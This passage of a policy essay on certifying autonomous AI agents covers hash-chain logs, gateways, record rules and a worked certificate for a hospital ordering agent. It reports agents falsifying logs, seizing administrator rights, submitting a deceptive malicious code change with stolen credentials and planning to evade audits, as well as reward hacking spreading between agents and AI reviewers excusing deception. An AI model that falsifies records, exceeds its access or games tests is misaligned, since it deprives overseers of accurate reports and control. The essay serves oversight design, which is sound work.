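If the operator changes $900 to $90 and leaves the fingerprints alone, anyone who recalculates them will notice. If the operator also updates the fingerprints, the altered log is consistent, but its last fingerprint is now 75 instead of 27. A regulator who received the 27 on the day of the third payment can tell that somebody has rewritten the log. So the chain protects the record only if an outsider holds the latest fingerprint.

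The toy formula is easy to cheat because a payment of $997 gives the same fingerprint as one of $900. Real hash functions produce numbers so large and unpredictable that nobody has a practical way to find such a match. They also let a company deposit a fingerprint with a regulator without handing over its customers' data.

An operator can still rewrite anything it has added to the log since the last deposit, so an agent that makes thousands of payments an hour needs frequent deposits. The regulator can tell that the log has changed but can't recover the original entries unless someone outside the company also keeps a copy.

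A bigger limit is that a hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. If the agent makes a fourth payment through an account the log doesn't cover, the chain still ends in 27 and passes every check. A chain also doesn't show whether an entry is true. The falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts were false when the system first recorded them, so a chain would have preserved them unchanged.

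### Logging outside the agent

Because an agent can write false entries, something else has to write the log. This is usually a gateway, a separate program that passes the agent's requests to outside systems. The gateway holds the passwords, so the agent can't reach the bank without it. When the agent wants to pay a supplier, the gateway checks the request against the agent's limits, sends it, and records both the request and the bank's reply. If the agent writes $40 in its own notes but requests $900, the gateway records $900.

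This also puts the log out of the agent's reach, provided the agent can't break into the gateway. That can't be assumed, because agents in the July case got administrator rights over machines that held part of the evidence. A gateway should therefore send its entries immediately to storage where no credential available to the agent can change or delete them.

A gateway can monitor only the traffic that goes through it. In July the agents exchanged most of their messages through a system that OpenAI provided for another purpose, and some through outside services. A certifier would have to try to get around the gateway, or hire people to try, and repeat the attempt whenever the agent gets a new model or tool.

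Records from the other side of a transaction help to find actions the gateway missed. If the bank's statement shows four payments and the gateway's log shows three, one payment took another route. Hugging Face and OpenAI did something like this by accident when they compared credentials. An operator could do it deliberately every night for payments, but other actions are harder to check this way. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file without changing it may leave a trace only if the file's owner logs who opens it.

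### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A log that includes this reasoning appears to record the model's motives, which a flight recorder cannot do. Knowing those motives would help a certifier decide whether the model achieved a good result by improper means.

Experiments from 2025 gave mixed evidence on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a note that appeared to give away the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. METR found later that year that written reasoning was much more revealing when the hint was too complicated to use without working through it step by step. That is encouraging for long missions,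 which need a lot of reasoning. But deciding to use a forbidden account might take no more thought than answering a multiple-choice question, so the written reasoning might not mention it.

The July 2026 transcripts provide evidence from outside such tests, and it is only partly reassuring. Agents wrote openly about cheating, and about joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Without those passages, investigators would probably still believe that the agents were trying to get the answers. However, the agents also wrongly thought that the scoring software would read their transcripts, and many of them researched how to falsify or delete them. Agents that expect an audit may change what they write to suit the auditor. OpenAI's own risk scale allows for models that can reliably evade monitoring of their written reasoning.

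An agent's reasoning can also sway whoever reads it. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI system that summarised this for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about.

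An auditor should therefore establish what happened from the gateway's log and the other party's records, and use the agent's reasoning mainly to decide where to look. If the agent writes that it knows an action is forbidden and then takes it, that is strong evidence against the agent, but reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is very weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

### Flight recorders and other record rules

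Regulators have written rules for records in several of the fields where machines or software can do harm.

| Rule | What the record captures | Protection against loss or change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flight recorders | Flight data such as speed, altitude and control movements, plus sound from the cockpit | A casing built to survive a crash | The last 25 hours of data; for sound, 2 hours on many older aircraft |
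| California's law on autonomous vehicles | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Read-only storage | Three years after the collision |
| FDA rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Who created, changed or deleted a record, and when | Changes may not hide earlier entries | As long as the record itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | No requirement for tamper-evidence | At least six months |

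Flight recorders come closest to independent custody. The airline owns the recorder, but after a crash it must preserve the device for federal investigators, who read it in their own laboratory. The weak point has been how long the recorder keeps its audio. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. That May, Congress ordered airliners to carry voice recorders that keep 25 hours of audio.

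California's rule requires a recording of at least the 30 seconds before a collision. When the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, the most important part came after the impact, which the rule did not require anyone to record. Cruise did have video of the dragging, but the regulator had trouble getting to see it. An agent's record also needs to continue past the first sign of failure, because what the agent does next may cause most of the damage.

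The FDA's 1997 rules are the strictest about edits. If a laboratory technician corrects a patient's blood pressure from 180 to 130, the system has to keep the 180 and record who changed it and when. FDA inspectors may review and copy the trail. But the rules were written for people entering data, and they do not require an outsider to hold a copy or a fingerprint of the trail. The company keeps the trail, and others have to trust that it hasn't bypassed its own software.

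The EU AI Act's logging articles are the only rules in the table written for AI. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control. Authorities can ask providers for the logs. Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the Australian case, but not for a medical error that emerged slowly. The Act mostly doesn't specify what logs must contain, except for remote biometric identification, where they must name the people who checked each match. Extending that requirement to every consequential action by an agent would be a modest change, while taking the logs out of the operator's sole control would be a larger one.

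### The control tower

The United Arab Emirates' control tower addresses completeness most directly, since no federal agency may run an agent outside it. Its human and AI auditors will have a lot of material to review. McMullen reports that the government aims to move half of federal services and operations to AI within two years, and that its first agents already work in areas from tax auditing to customer support.

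If an AI tax agent flags a shop for an audit and the shopkeeper objects, an official could look up which agent made the decision, what data it used and what reasons it gave. The data and the action would be more useful evidence than the reasons. AI auditors can read far more than people can, but those that Wijk and colleagues used missed data, invented differences between datasets and excused deception. People would need to recheck the cases that AI auditors flag and a random sample of those they pass.

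McMullen thinks the tower is a serious step that needs additions. She wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to an accountable person and to a mandate with limits and an end date. She wants the government to be able to cancel that mandate in one place and have every system refuse the agent at once. She also wants an audit trail that is signed at each step and that an auditor can verify without trusting the agent or its supplier.

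The tower gives the government what Australia lacked, records that don't depend on an AI company's account. The shopkeeper doesn't get the same protection, because the government runs the agent, holds the log and employs the auditors. The problem could spread abroad, since the country has created a company, TAMM Global, to license its AI platform to other states, and any state that adopts it will have to decide who controls the records. A hash chain would partly solve the problem in both places at little expense. If the tower sent its latest fingerprint every hour to a court or a foreign audit office, the government could no longer rewrite an old decision unnoticed, and the outside body would not have to see any taxpayer's file.

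## What the regimes share, and a certificate worked through for one agent

Governments and companies approve machines that work unsupervised in at least six different ways.

| Regime | What gets approval | Who approves | Main evidence | Records | Changes | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (US) | A design, then each manufacturer, aircraft, airline and pilot | The FAA | Failure analysis, traced software, flight tests | Flight data and cockpit sound | Amended certificate, with affected checks repeated | The FAA grounds the aircraft |
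| Diagnostic AI (IDx-DR) | One device for one use | The FDA, plus a review board during risky trials | A clinical trial against expert readings | Server logs and reports of harm | An agreed protocol or a new submission | The FDA can order a recall |
| Prescription AI (Utah) | One company's pilot | Two offices in one state department | How often doctors agree with the AI | Decision logs and monthly reports | No repeat of the first review phase | The state can end the agreement at any time |
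| Driverless vehicles (Britain) | A vehicle in named places and conditions | The transport secretary | A test of safe and legal driving | Safety information from the company | The company must keep the vehicle up to standard | Suspension or narrower limits |
| Autonomous weapons (US) | A weapon for a stated use | Senior officials, twice | Realistic tests and legal review | Records for "relevant personnel" | Substantial changes go back to review | A decision inside the department |
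| Frontier models (US) | A model's release | The developer, unless the government intervenes | Company tests and some government tests | Company logs and safety reports | A new company review | Withdrawal by the company or on government orders |

Britain's scheme is not yet running, and Utah's agreement gives permission without certifying anything.

### Bounded jobs and open-ended ones

All six regimes rely heavily on evidence from the organisation that wants the approval. Most also limit approval to a particular use and give someone the power to end it quickly. They differ in when the evidence arrives. The FAA expects nearly all of it before an airliner carries passengers, while Utah and California have learned much of what they know from use with real patients and on real streets. Learning this way is easier to defend for taxis because minor crashes happen often enough to give a warning,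 while a patient who stays on the wrong medicine may show no warning signs.

The most important difference for AI agents is how open-ended the job is. IDx-DR gives one of two answers. Utah's prescription AI can renew 192 products that a doctor has already prescribed. A driverless taxi encounters endless street scenes, but it can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal. In each case an examiner can usually tell which responses are wrong and count how often they occur. An office agent told to cut costs might renegotiate a lease, cancel an insurance policy or dismiss the night guard, and whether any of these is a mistake depends on facts that nobody wrote down beforehand.

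A developer can close much of this gap by limiting a general agent to a short list of actions. But every limit that makes the agent easier to certify also removes some of the freedom that made it attractive.

### A shop that makes a profit

Supervising an agent by its results seems to avoid the problem, because people can often describe the result they want even when they can't list the steps. The startup Andon Labs tried this with a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) reported that the founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave an agent called Luna complete control and observed.

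Luna had $100,000 to open the shop and was supposed to make a profit. It picked the stock and hired people to run the premises. Backlund said it was making a profit, according to ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*. A supervisor who looked only at the reported profit would have approved.

Yet early on the shop had taken in only about $2,000, and the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) points to an obvious mistake. Mistakes like that are slow to show up in profit. Suppose an agent buys 500 candles at $10 each and sells 50 of them at $25. Ordinary accounting treats the unsold candles as an asset, so the shop reports a gross profit of $750 on candles, even though it has spent $5,000 and taken in $1,250. The loss appears only when someone admits that nobody will buy the other 450.

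It is also unclear whether the "profit" figure accounts for rent and the cost of fitting out the shop. The figure does not measure whether the agent treated its staff fairly, paid suppliers on time or told customers the truth. A profit at one shop over a few weeks may also have been luck.

An agent can also do well until somebody tries to trick it. Andon Labs and Anthropic had earlier had an agent run a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people soon manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Sales figures from a week when nobody tried to trick the agent would not have revealed that weakness.

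The shop is still useful as an experiment. Backlund said the aim was to understand how models behave in situations that may become common, and the candles are as informative for that purpose as the profit. A certifier also needs information about both an agent's behavior and its results.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Judging agents only by results may also encourage them to break rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty automated test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

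When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Acceptance itself seems to cause part of the cheating. When lone agents read one sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. 4 out of 68 cheated when their record was equally empty but did not include that sentence. An organisation that rewards agents for good results and never checks their methods sends them much the same message.

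Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Early warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. However, once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

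Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. All 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on the next problem, so the habit did not always last. Behaviour also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

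Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may not apply to agents that buy goods or book travel. They are still a good reason to test an agent alongside the others it will work with. A developer that tested the OpenAI model alone would have found a cheating rate of 7 per cent, far below its rate alongside other agents.

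### Supervisors argue about human review

People have to check an agent's methods, and financial supervisors spent much of 2026 debating how much of this checking they can do. In a summary of discussions with banks and insurers, the Bank of England (2026) recorded doubts about keeping a "human in the loop", a person who approves what the system does. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reported this under a headline about regulators conceding that oversight can't scale. But the doubts came from firms, which would save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

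The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, moved closer to the firms' view that summer. She told a conference of central bankers that relying on a person to approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported. The Bank was considering circuit breakers that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a crash. In the published speech, Breeden (2026) also noted that the length of software task that models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. A review team that can keep up this year may therefore fall behind next year.

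In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published draft advice titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It describes six forms of human oversight, ranging from approving every decision to "human-in-command", where people set an agent's limits and decide how much autonomy it has. The Asian Banker understood the draft to favour human-in-command for agents because reviewing every decision does not scale. But the draft also recommends spot-checks, human approval or two sign-offs for large payments, and investigations of reviewers who approve everything. It advises firms to monitor agents' specific actions and the consequences, as well as the agents' output.

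GFMA (2026), a trade association that represents large financial firms worldwide, responded by asking the Board to avoid wording that might require human oversight in every case. It argued that automated controls can work better than manual checks for low-risk uses.

In its final, non-binding advice in October, the Board put more emphasis on human oversight. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board called intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and told firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like humans.

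Both sides accept that a person need not approve every harmless action, and they disagree mostly about which actions are harmless. A certificate for the highest tier can settle this by excluding the dangerous actions altogether. For example, if payments above $20,000 need a person's judgement, the agent has no power to make such payments, and a person makes them instead.

### What outcomes need alongside them

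With outcome oversight, supervisors don't have to understand an agent's reasoning, and the agent is free to find a better method than they would have chosen. It works best when results arrive quickly, someone other than the agent measures them, and people can reverse the bad ones. Few missions meet all three conditions, so a certifier has to add other checks.

Oversight of outcomes should cover several measures, because an agent can improve one figure at the expense of something that nobody measures. Andon's supervisors could have tracked cash, unsold stock, late invoices and staff complaints as well as profit. The figures should come from records that the agent can't create or change, such as bank statements.

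Hard limits are necessary because every outcome measure detects harm only after it has happened. Software that blocks orders above $20,000 can stop the first bad one, while a profit report shows it only after the money is gone.

Some harm takes too long to appear in monthly reports, so reviewers need to return to a group of finished missions later, for example after three months and again after a year. A shop's supervisors would find the 450 candles this way.

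Finally, reviewers have to read a sample of the agent's steps to find cases where it broke a rule but got good results. Suppose an agent places 400 orders a day and reviewers read a random 20 of them. If the agent breaks a rule in 1 order in 100, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example within 15 days. If it breaks one in 1 order in 10,000, reaching the same chance takes about four years. Hard limits therefore have to prevent rare disasters, because random sampling works well only for finding frequent violations.

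A strong result on one of these checks can't make up for failing another. *Response to Consultation*, which the technology vendor Certavixx Technologies sent to the Financial Stability Board, argues that some failures should rule out approval whatever an organisation's other strengths. Its examples include unrestricted access to customers' money, an alterable audit trail and an untested emergency stop. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle in the floors they propose for banks.

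### An agent that orders medicines

Suppose a group of six hospitals wants an agent to manage its supply of medicines. The agent would place about 400 orders a day, and no person would approve individual orders. The hospitals, the certificate and all the figures in it are invented.

In its *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 certificate, says it wants assessors to define the whole deployment before they judge it. That includes the model, prompts, tools, memory, permissions and human escalation points. The company has a commercial interest in such assessments, but the advice is sound, because the same model can pose different risks when given a different prompt or password.

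The certificate would begin with an operating envelope.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Forecast demand, order medicines and move stock between the six hospitals |
| Medicines | 1,500 listed products, with no controlled drugs, trial medicines or drugs prepared for one patient |
| Suppliers | Eight wholesalers already under contract |
| Money | $20,000 an order and $500,000 a day |
| Quantity | No more than 30 days' expected use of any product |
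| Substitution | None, so a pharmacist chooses any replacement |
| Shortages | In a declared shortage of a medicine, the agent only proposes orders for it |
| Safe state | The agent stops, and a fixed reorder schedule takes over |

A gateway between the agent and the wholesalers would enforce these limits and hold the passwords. The safe state needs care because hospitals would run out of medicine if ordering stopped. Pharmacists would keep the fixed schedule up to date, and each hospital would hold ten days' stock of 60 critical medicines. That would give staff time to take over.

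### One question for the regulator and another for the board

The regulator would decide whether the risk to others is acceptable, primarily to patients but also to people outside the six hospitals. For example, if the agent learns to order early whenever a medicine looks likely to run short, the six hospitals stay stocked and every figure the group collects improves, but a hospital across town runs out. The group's directors have little reason to object, so someone else has to. The 30-day limit would restrain such hoarding, and the regulator could check for it in the wholesalers' data.

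The directors would decide whether the group will accept responsibility for the consequences and fund the controls. The group would have to pay for the spare stock, the pharmacists who check a sample of orders, the staff who can still order by hand, and compensation for anyone the agent harms. A regulator can approve a sound design without knowing whether the group will still be paying those pharmacists in the second year.

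Neither answer can replace the other, because a board's willingness to compensate injured patients doesn't make the injuries acceptable, and a regulator's approval doesn't fund the compensation. This division also partly answers GFMA's argument that boards should concentrate on risk appetite and accountability, not on technical approval of models. Under this certificate, the directors would not judge the model, but the agent could not start until they voted to approve its deployment.

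Each body would need evidence of its own, since the 737 MAX showed how one company's account can mislead two overseers at once.

| | Regulator | Board of directors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Its own scenarios on a sealed copy of the agent, which the developer has not seen | A three-day drill in which staff run the supply with the agent switched off |
| People | Inspectors and pharmacists it employs | Outside pharmacists who report to the directors, not to the managers who want the agent |
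| Data | Orders and deliveries directly from the wholesalers | Ward records, staff complaints and a costed budget for the controls |
| Reasons to refuse | Patients or other hospitals would bear too much risk | The group could not take over quickly or pay for the controls |

The regulator's scenarios might include a price with a misplaced decimal point, a sudden recall, and an email from a criminal posing as a wholesaler. The regulator should write new scenarios for each renewal, or developers will train their agents on the old ones.

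### Records and results

For every order, the gateway would record the agent's identity and version, the stock figures it used, the limits that applied, the exact request and the wholesaler's reply. It would also record blocked orders and any change a person made. Every hour it would copy the new entries to storage outside the group's control and send the regulator the latest fingerprint of a hash chain. The group would keep the records for ten years.

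The certificate would not depend on the agent's written reasoning, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommends treating as an unverified explanation.

The group would then compare results with several measures.

| Measure | Source | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that patients miss or receive late because of stock | Ward medication records | Harm that an average would hide |
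| Critical medicines with less than five days' stock | A weekly count by hand | Errors in the agent's stock data |
| Medicines that expire unused | Pharmacy waste records | Overordering, perhaps two years later |
| The group's share of a scarce medicine | Wholesalers' data | Hoarding at other hospitals' expense |
| Prices above the contract rate | Invoices | Waste or fraud |
| Orders that broke a rule or nearly did | A random 20 orders a day | Good results by improper means |

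Expired medicines are the hospital's equivalent of the candles. An agent that buys too much can avoid shortages for two years before the excess expires, so the group would have to trace expired stock back to the version of the agent that ordered it.

### Seventy-five days without a serious error

The agent would have to complete a supervised trial before its orders could go ahead without individual approval. Pharmacists would check every order, and the examiners would count as a serious error any wrong medicine, strength or quantity that could harm a patient, even if a pharmacist corrected it in time.

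Suppose the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1 order in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent needs to process about 30,000 orders in a row without a serious error. At 400 orders a day, that takes 75 days. A single serious error would raise the requirement to about 47,400 orders, or 119 days.

The agent would place 146,000 orders a year, so it could pass with an error rate just under 1 in 10,000 and still make about 14 or 15 serious errors every year. To show that the rate is below one a year, the trial would need 438,000 orders without a serious error, which would take three years. The regulator therefore has to rely on the hard limits, and on pharmacists and nurses who check medicines before patients receive them, to keep most errors from doing harm.

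A good agent can also fail by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than the target, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 30,000 orders without an error. But a regulator that let agents restart the test without limit would give a bad agent repeated chances to pass by luck. The regulator should count all the orders and errors of the same version together.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but one bad forecast might spoil 30 orders on the same morning. Vaid's results suggest that if the group used several agents with a shared record, one agent's accepted shortcut could spread to the others. A trial from June to August would also miss the winter flu season, so the regulator would need to simulate it.

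The count excludes orders that the agent should have placed but didn't, so an agent that ordered nothing would have a perfect record. The trial therefore needs a separate requirement that no critical medicine runs out, which examiners would check by inspecting the shelves.

### When the model changes

The 75 days are evidence about one version of the agent. If its supplier replaces the underlying language model on day 60, the first 24,000 orders come from a system the hospitals no longer use. The new model may be better on average and still make a mistake the old one never made. Unless someone can show that the change leaves ordering unaffected, the count has to start again.

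PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's final advice that new tools or prompts can also change an agent's actions. The certificate would therefore cover the agent's prompts, tools and permissions. The supplier would also have to keep the certified model available for the full year.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company prefers targeted reassessment where a developer can demonstrate which parts of a system a change does not affect. This is feasible for a new invoice template but much harder for a new language model, because nobody can identify which part of the model handles insulin.

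A change control plan, like those the FDA approves for medical devices, could shorten the repeat trial without eliminating it. The group would replay the situations behind the original trial's 30,000 orders to the new version and compare its orders with the old ones. If 29,400 matched, pharmacists would have to examine only the 600 that differed, which would take about 20 hours at two minutes each. A match is reassuring only if the old order was right, which is why the replay uses orders from the trial, when pharmacists checked every one. The replay can't show how the new version's orders would change stock over the following weeks, so the plan should also include a live trial of perhaps 30 days in which a person approves each order. The regulator should treat this shorter trial as weaker evidence.

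### Expiry and suspension

The certificate would expire after 12 months. To renew it, the regulator would run new scenarios and the board would vote again on the budget and the year's results. Without an expiry date, the group could keep running the agent long after the people who understood it had left.

The chief pharmacist could stop the agent at any time without asking anyone. Either the regulator or the board could suspend the certificate on its own, but the agent could resume only when both agreed. This rule favours caution and lets either body act in an emergency without having to persuade the other.

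| Event | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| An order gets past a hard limit | The agent stops at all six hospitals |
| The log has a gap or doesn't match an invoice | The agent stops until the group explains the difference |
| A patient misses a critical dose because of an order | A pharmacist approves every order for that medicine |
| One wholesaler's data becomes unreliable | The agent may not order from that wholesaler |
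| The group or supplier hides a change or an incident | The regulator suspends the certificate and can fine the company |

Partial restrictions are useful because a regulator that can only allow or forbid an agent will hesitate to act on a small problem. The first two events in the table justify a complete stop because they undermine the controls that every other judgement depends on.

### Cost, delay and false assurance

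The trial would take about 1,000 hours of pharmacists' time, at two minutes an order. After that, carefully reviewing 20 orders a day, at ten minutes each, would take a little over three hours daily. The total for the first year would be about 2,000 hours, compared with about 4,900 if people approved all 400 orders every day. The certificate would therefore save around 2,900 hours, or less than two full-time jobs, not counting what the group would pay for the gateway, the outside pharmacists and the regulator's tests.

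Two pharmacists could read every order within a working day, because this agent does not act thousands of times an hour like those in the debate about machine speed. Its hospitals could reasonably keep the two pharmacists. The argument for certification rests more on the quality of review, since people who approve 400 orders a day tend to stop reading them, while reviewers with 20 orders and ten minutes for each have time to check the stock figures behind them.

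If 20 such hospital groups used the same configuration, they could share the cost of the tests, and together they would place 8,000 orders a day and reach 30,000 in less than four days. But four days of orders would cover even fewer conditions than 75 days, and a fault in the shared agent would affect all 20 groups at once. A regulator could still require the full 75 days and use the additional orders to demand a stricter error rate.

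Delaying certification also harms people if the agent would have prevented drug shortages. The Bank of England heard that cautious risk departments may already be slowing the use of AI, and GFMA complains that inconsistent rules across countries add cost without adding safety. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting one another's raw test data. Each should still make its own decision, because the danger from a drug shortage or a weak wholesaler may be purely local.

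Industry would also strongly influence the requirements. Firms that deploy agents tend to ask for flexible rules, and firms that sell assurance tend to ask for more of it. Both may be right on particular points, and a regulator with few engineers will need their help. It can protect itself from undue influence by publishing the reasons for each decision, writing its own test scenarios and paying some of its reviewers from public money. If it can't afford these measures, it shouldn't issue the certificate.

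False assurance is harder to prevent. Nurses may check deliveries less carefully once they hear that the ordering system has government approval, and managers may cut the sampling budget after a quiet year. The certificate should therefore state on its first page that the evidence is compatible with as many as 14 serious ordering errors a year. Hospital managers would then have a reason to keep the remaining checks, and patients' representatives could argue that 14 is too many.
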